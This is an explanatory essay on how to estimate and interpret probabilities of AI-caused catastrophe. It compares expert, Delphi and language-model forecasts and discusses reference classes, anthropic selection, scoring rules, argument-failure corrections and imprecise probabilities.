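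The axioms of probability require a person's credences to be consistent with each other. For example, nobody should give extinction a higher probability than the death of at least 10% of humanity. But one person can consistently believe that the risk is 0.1% and another that it is 20%.

We may not need to interpret every probability the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* suggests that the different interpretations may analyze several different concepts. A query risk can be a frequency or a propensity of the model, while the probability of a one-off catastrophe is most naturally a credence.

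### Which cases are similar enough?

People often start from the frequency of similar events when forming a credence, but the answer depends on what counts as similar. Earlier technologies are one possible comparison for advanced AI, and none has caused human extinction. Another is the arrival of a more capable species, which has led to many extinctions, including those of large animals that humans hunted. The most relevant class, AI systems more capable than humans in every respect, has no past cases from which to calculate a frequency.

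This is the reference class problem, which also arises for ordinary risks. One person's estimated chance of living to 90, for example, depends on whether we group them by country, job or family history. Hájek notes that the right class intuitively depends on all the relevant evidence, but that it is unclear how to decide what is relevant without already using probabilities. In *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007), he argued that other interpretations of probability face versions of the same problem. Calling a probability a credence therefore does not remove the problem, unless any consistent credence is as good as any other.

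### No catastrophe so far

Language models have been in wide public use for about four years without a global catastrophe. Even if we generously assume that these years were independent and had the same risk, the zero-failure formula gives a 95% upper bound of 53% on the annual risk, so this record is very weak evidence that the risk is low.

The assumptions are also false, because the systems have changed. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) reports that, according to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, existing systems could not make humanity lose control. If that is correct, this kind of catastrophe could not have happened in those years, so its absence is no evidence about what will happen when systems are capable of causing it.

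Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, describe a further reason for caution. People can look back only on a history that left someone alive to do so. Suppose that a catastrophe strikes half of 1,000 inhabited planets and kills everyone on 90% of the planets it strikes. Then 500 planets escape, 450 lose all their inhabitants, and 50 survive the catastrophe. Only 50 of the 550 planets that still have inhabitants, or 9%, have a catastrophe in their past, although the true risk was 50%. In general, if the risk is P and a catastrophe kills everyone with probability Q, the share among survivors is

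P(1 − Q)/(1 − PQ)

If the catastrophe always kills everyone, the share is zero whatever the risk was.

Teruji Thomas, in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), argues that this selection effect does not bias estimates from the historical record. One reason to agree is that survival is itself evidence about the risk. Compare the 50% risk with a risk of 1%, under which 990 of the 1,000 planets escape catastrophe, nine lose their inhabitants and one survives a catastrophe. Under the lower risk, a clean record is only 1.10 times as likely among inhabited planets, but a planet is also 1.80 times as likely to remain inhabited. Multiplying the two gives 1.98, the same as the ratio of 990 to 500 we would have used if we had ignored selection.

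The philosopher John Leslie's firing squad example supports the same conclusion. A prisoner who survives when 50 marksmen fire at him can reasonably suspect that they meant to miss, even though he could not have observed his own death.

A defender of the anthropic shadow can reply that if many planets are inhabited, some will have survivors under either hypothesis. Philosophers disagree about what our own survival shows in that case. If we reason as though we were chosen at random from all observers who exist, the clean record favours the lower risk by only 1.10 to 1. If we also weight each hypothesis by the number of observers it implies, the ratio is 1.98 to 1 again.

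The dispute over selection matters most for extinction, which would leave no observers. A disaster that killed 10% of humanity would still leave 90% to record it, so selection cannot explain why the record contains no such disaster caused by AI. Changes in AI systems over time are a more serious problem for most current estimates.

### What the current estimates refer to

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of AI experts between May 19 and June 10, 2026, about the probability of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert gave a probability of 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100.

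On September 10, the Forecasting Research Institute asked four language models a similar question. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives their median answers as 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. For 2050, answers ranged from 1.5% for Claude Opus 5 to 7.5% for GPT-6 Astra. According to the institute's project page, *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), each model chooses its own web searches and reads the sources it finds. The models may therefore have read human estimates, including the panel's, so their answers are not independent confirmation.

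The Delphi method asks experts the same questions over several rounds and shows them each other's anonymous answers between rounds. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used three rounds with 272 experts to assess 24 kinds of risk. The experts gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% probability of a catastrophic outcome within five years if organisations and governments added no new AI-specific safeguards. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities.

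The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* reports that Evan Hubinger, who works on AI alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at greater than 10%. He gave this personal estimate on X in September.

Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models how likely AI is to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", without specifying a time period. The median answer was 10%. Kauk thinks the answers probably reflect the training data, including published surveys of experts, and 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or similar sources.

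| Who | Event | By when | Method | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel | AI-related deaths of more than 10% of people within five years | 2030; 2050 | Median of experts | 0.3%; 2% |
| Four language models | Deaths of at least 10% of people, with AI as the proximate cause | 2030; 2050 | Median of models | 0.47%; 6% |
| Delphi study | More than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm | September 2030 | Mean of experts, separately for each risk | At least 10% for 18 of 24 risks |
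| Evan Hubinger | Human extinction | Within a decade | Personal judgement | More than 10% |
| 241 language models | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | No date | Median of models | 10% |

### Why the figures differ

The probability can depend heavily on the choice of event. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 2% probability to the deaths of more than 10% of people by 2050, and 62% to an AI-driven event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The experts gave a 25% chance that the second event would happen by 2031, apparently assuming that it happens at all. That would make the overall probability by 2031 about 16% (25% of 62%), close to many of the Delphi figures.

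The Delphi study's definition of catastrophe is also much broader than mass death. MIT FutureTech's severity scale includes authoritarian lock-in and a total surveillance state among the catastrophic outcomes, and experts had to use the most severe level that applied to any type of harm. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that the researchers raised the financial threshold from $10 billion to $100 billion after a pilot, because some risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) described the result as a one-in-five chance of dangerous weapons capabilities or "mass harm that could kill millions", although an expert who expected only a very large financial loss would have contributed to the same figure.

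Individual estimates change meaning in a similar way. The Los Angeles Times' own summary replaces Hubinger's "within the next decade" with "this decade", which leaves less than half the time. The Forecasting Research Institute describes an estimate by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as a 25% chance of human extinction within a few decades. Scribner describes it as a 10–25% chance of "a catastrophic outcome".

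Means and medians can differ greatly even when everyone answers the same question. Kauk compared the language models with 1,321 AI researchers from an earlier survey. The researchers' median answer was 5%, but their mean was 16.2%, because some gave very high figures. The Delphi study reports means and the institute reports medians, which may explain part of the gap between their results.

The estimates also depend on assumptions about the future. The Delphi estimate for dangerous capabilities falls from 21.5% to 12% with cost-effective safeguards. In the institute's survey, the median expert put the risk by 2030 at 0.08% if AI progress is slow and at 1% if it is rapid.

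The selection of experts may have raised the Delphi figures. Some experts nominated themselves, and they rated only risks in their own areas, so 34 to 163 people rated each risk. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that such people may be unusually concerned about those risks. They also describe their results as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies. For dangerous capabilities, the 95% interval from 16.9% to 26.4% shows how much the average might vary between samples of similar experts, not how far it may be from the true risk.

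The 18 probabilities also cannot be combined into one, because the risks overlap and Saeri and colleagues did not ask about them jointly. If the risks were independent and each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. Taken at face value, the actual figures allow that chance to be anywhere from 21.5%, if the largest risk includes all the others, to 100%.

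Some of the estimates conflict in ways that their different definitions cannot explain. Extinction within a decade would almost certainly involve the deaths of more than 10% of people within a five-year period. Anyone who agrees with Hubinger must therefore give the institute's event a probability of more than 10% by 2036, which is at least five times the panel's figure for 2050.

### Scoring a forecaster

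If a forecaster gives an event a 2% probability, whether it happens isn't enough to show if the forecast was good. Judging forecasters requires many forecasts and a way to score them. The logarithmic score gives a penalty of −ln q, where q is the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. It is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters minimize their expected penalty by reporting the probability they believe. For someone who believes an event has a 1% chance, the expected penalty is 0.056 for reporting 1%, 0.070 for reporting 0.1% and 0.127 for reporting 10%.

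Suppose now that two people forecast a long series of independent rare events, each with a true probability of 0.1%. One always says 0.1% and the other always says 1%. Whenever an event fails to happen, the result favours the first forecaster by a factor of 0.999/0.99, or 1.009. Whenever one happens, it favours the second by a factor of 10. The average gain in the logarithm of the first forecaster's advantage is

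0.999 × ln(0.999/0.99) + 0.001 × ln(0.001/0.01) = 0.00674 per question

Evidence of 20 to 1 has a natural logarithm of about 3.0, and the average log evidence reaches that after about 445 questions. The actual evidence still depends on luck. There is a 64% chance that none of the 445 events happens, which gives evidence of 56 to 1 for the better forecaster, and a 29% chance that exactly one happens, which gives only 5.6 to 1.

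At one question a year, 445 questions would take 445 years, and successive years of AI development are not independent. The outcome of a single event may not settle even a very large disagreement. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a study in which a concerned group gave an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 a 20% chance and a sceptical group gave it 0.12%. If the century ends without a catastrophe, that will favour the sceptics by only 0.9988/0.8, or about 1.25 to 1. A catastrophe, which people might not survive to analyse, would favour the concerned group by about 167 to 1.

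The two groups therefore looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. The answer to one of the best questions they found would be expected to narrow their 20-percentage-point gap by only about 1 point. This suggests that much of the disagreement is about things we will not learn in the next few years.

### Does a good record on other questions help?

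Another approach is to trust forecasters who have done well on questions with known answers. Epoch AI describes ForecastBench, a test that asks language models about events whose outcomes aren't yet known. Some questions come from prediction markets, and others from databases of conflicts, economic statistics and share prices. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the test, a model matched superforecasters, people with unusually accurate forecasting records, in July 2026.

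This is a reason to take automated forecasts more seriously than guesses. But even an excellent score on ordinary questions is little evidence of accuracy about catastrophes, because a forecaster can be accurate about elections and share prices and still be wrong by a factor of ten about events with a 0.1% chance.

The scores may also overstate a model's own ability. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reports that several models copied market prices from their prompts. GPT-4.5 gave exactly the market's figure on 26 of 122 questions. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has a commercial interest in how models compare with people. But its objection is a good one, because a model estimating the probability of human extinction would have no reliable market price to copy.

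### Scores and the shape of the tail

Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, prove that no amount of data lets scoring rules reliably assess features such as the tail index, which depend only on how a distribution behaves at its far end. No scoring rule gives forecasters the lowest expected penalty exactly when they report the correct tail index. Even if forecasters report their entire distribution, a proper scoring rule cannot reliably separate those with the right tail index from those with the wrong one.

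A tiny change to a distribution can completely change its tail. Suppose losses follow a distribution F with tail index 0, and a rival forecaster mixes F with a heavy-tailed distribution G, giving G a weight of one in a million. The mixture has the tail index of G, because G eventually dominates at extreme values. But the rival's average logarithmic penalty is at most about 0.000001 higher than that of someone who forecasts F. Getting 20-to-1 evidence against the rival would take at least about 3 million observations on average. A smaller weight would require even more, so no fixed number of observations is enough for every such rival.

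Despite the theorem, we can still score forecasts about a fixed threshold, such as whether losses exceed $1 billion, because that is a yes-or-no event and proper scoring rules work for it. The problem is using good scores at thresholds that losses often exceed as evidence about the far tail.

### When the argument may be wrong

Engineers can also estimate the probability of an accident that has never happened by breaking it into steps. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 did this for nuclear power stations. For example, if a dangerous fault occurs once in 1,000 years, and two independent safeguards each fail once in 1,000 times, the probability of an accident is 10⁻⁹ a year.

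This calculation is only as reliable as its list of steps. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that the classical method assumes engineers can broadly identify in advance the ways a system may fail. They consider this a poor fit for AI systems with general abilities that work in open-ended environments, and find no consensus on which method to use instead.

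Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how much a possible mistake matters when the calculated risk is tiny. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

Suppose the argument puts the risk at 10⁻⁹, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is wrong, in which case the risk is 1%. The case where the argument is right contributes about 10⁻⁹ to the total risk, and the case where it is wrong contributes 0.001 × 0.01, or 10⁻⁵. The total is about 10⁻⁵, ten thousand times the calculated figure. Refining the calculation to give 10⁻¹², for example, would hardly change the total.

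Ord and his co-authors discuss real examples of such mistakes. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of about 6 megatons and got 15, because they had overlooked a reaction in one form of lithium, an error that even perfect arithmetic would not have corrected.

A second argument can help if it does not share the first one's flaws. If two arguments each have an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is 1 in a million, and the total risk falls to about 1 in 100 million. But arguments about the same system often share assumptions, just as separately written programs often share faults.

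One reply is that the 1% risk given a mistake is a guess. An argument can fail because of a harmless slip even when the risk is tiny. If the risk given a mistake is one in a million instead of 1%, the total is 2 × 10⁻⁹, twice the calculated figure. Applying the 1% to every argument would imply that ordinary kitchen appliances have a 10⁻⁵ chance of destroying the world. So the correction is justified only if there is some reason, apart from the argument in question, to think that the catastrophe is possible. Many experts believe they have such a reason for advanced AI, though they disagree about how strong it is.

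The same formula applies to arguments for a high risk. If an argument gives a 50% risk but has a 20% chance of being wrong, in which case the risk is 1%, the total risk is about 40%. Doubt about the argument lowers this estimate by a fifth, whereas it raised the 10⁻⁹ estimate by a factor of 10,000. Very small probabilities therefore need the most confidence in the reasoning behind them.

### Giving a range instead of a number

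Geoffrey Hinton, who has put the risk at 10–20%, told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "just making a wild guess", according to Scribner. If so, giving a single number may suggest knowledge that nobody has. Supporters of imprecise probabilities would instead use the set of all probabilities that the evidence does not rule out.

In the example above, suppose we can say only that the chance of a mistake in the argument is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, and that the risk given a mistake is between one in a million and 10%. The total risk then lies between 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻³. A regulator who requires a risk below 10⁻⁶ can't tell from this range whether the system qualifies, although it would have seemed to clearly fail based on the single figure of 10⁻⁵.

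A regulator who has a range of probabilities still needs a rule for making decisions with it. A cautious regulator can act on the upper end, as in conservative Bayesian inference, which uses the worst prior that fits an assessor's beliefs. But if the upper end is high enough, this rule forbids almost everything, including precautions that carry small risks of their own. Other rules permit any action that is best under at least one probability in the range, which may allow nearly anything.

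Starting with a very wide range of credences also makes it hard to learn from evidence. Suppose someone starts with every credence between 0 and 1, excluding the two ends, and then sees evidence that favors no catastrophe by 20 to 1. A credence of 50% falls to about 5%, but one of 99.99% falls only to 99.8%, and others start even closer to 1, so the updated range is still everything between 0 and 1. To learn anything, they have to exclude some extreme credences at the start, and the evidence can't determine which.

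Ranges are also harder to score. A forecaster who always answers "between 0 and 100%" is never wrong, so a useful score has to reward narrower ranges. The right size for that reward depends on how much worse it is to be confidently wrong than vague.
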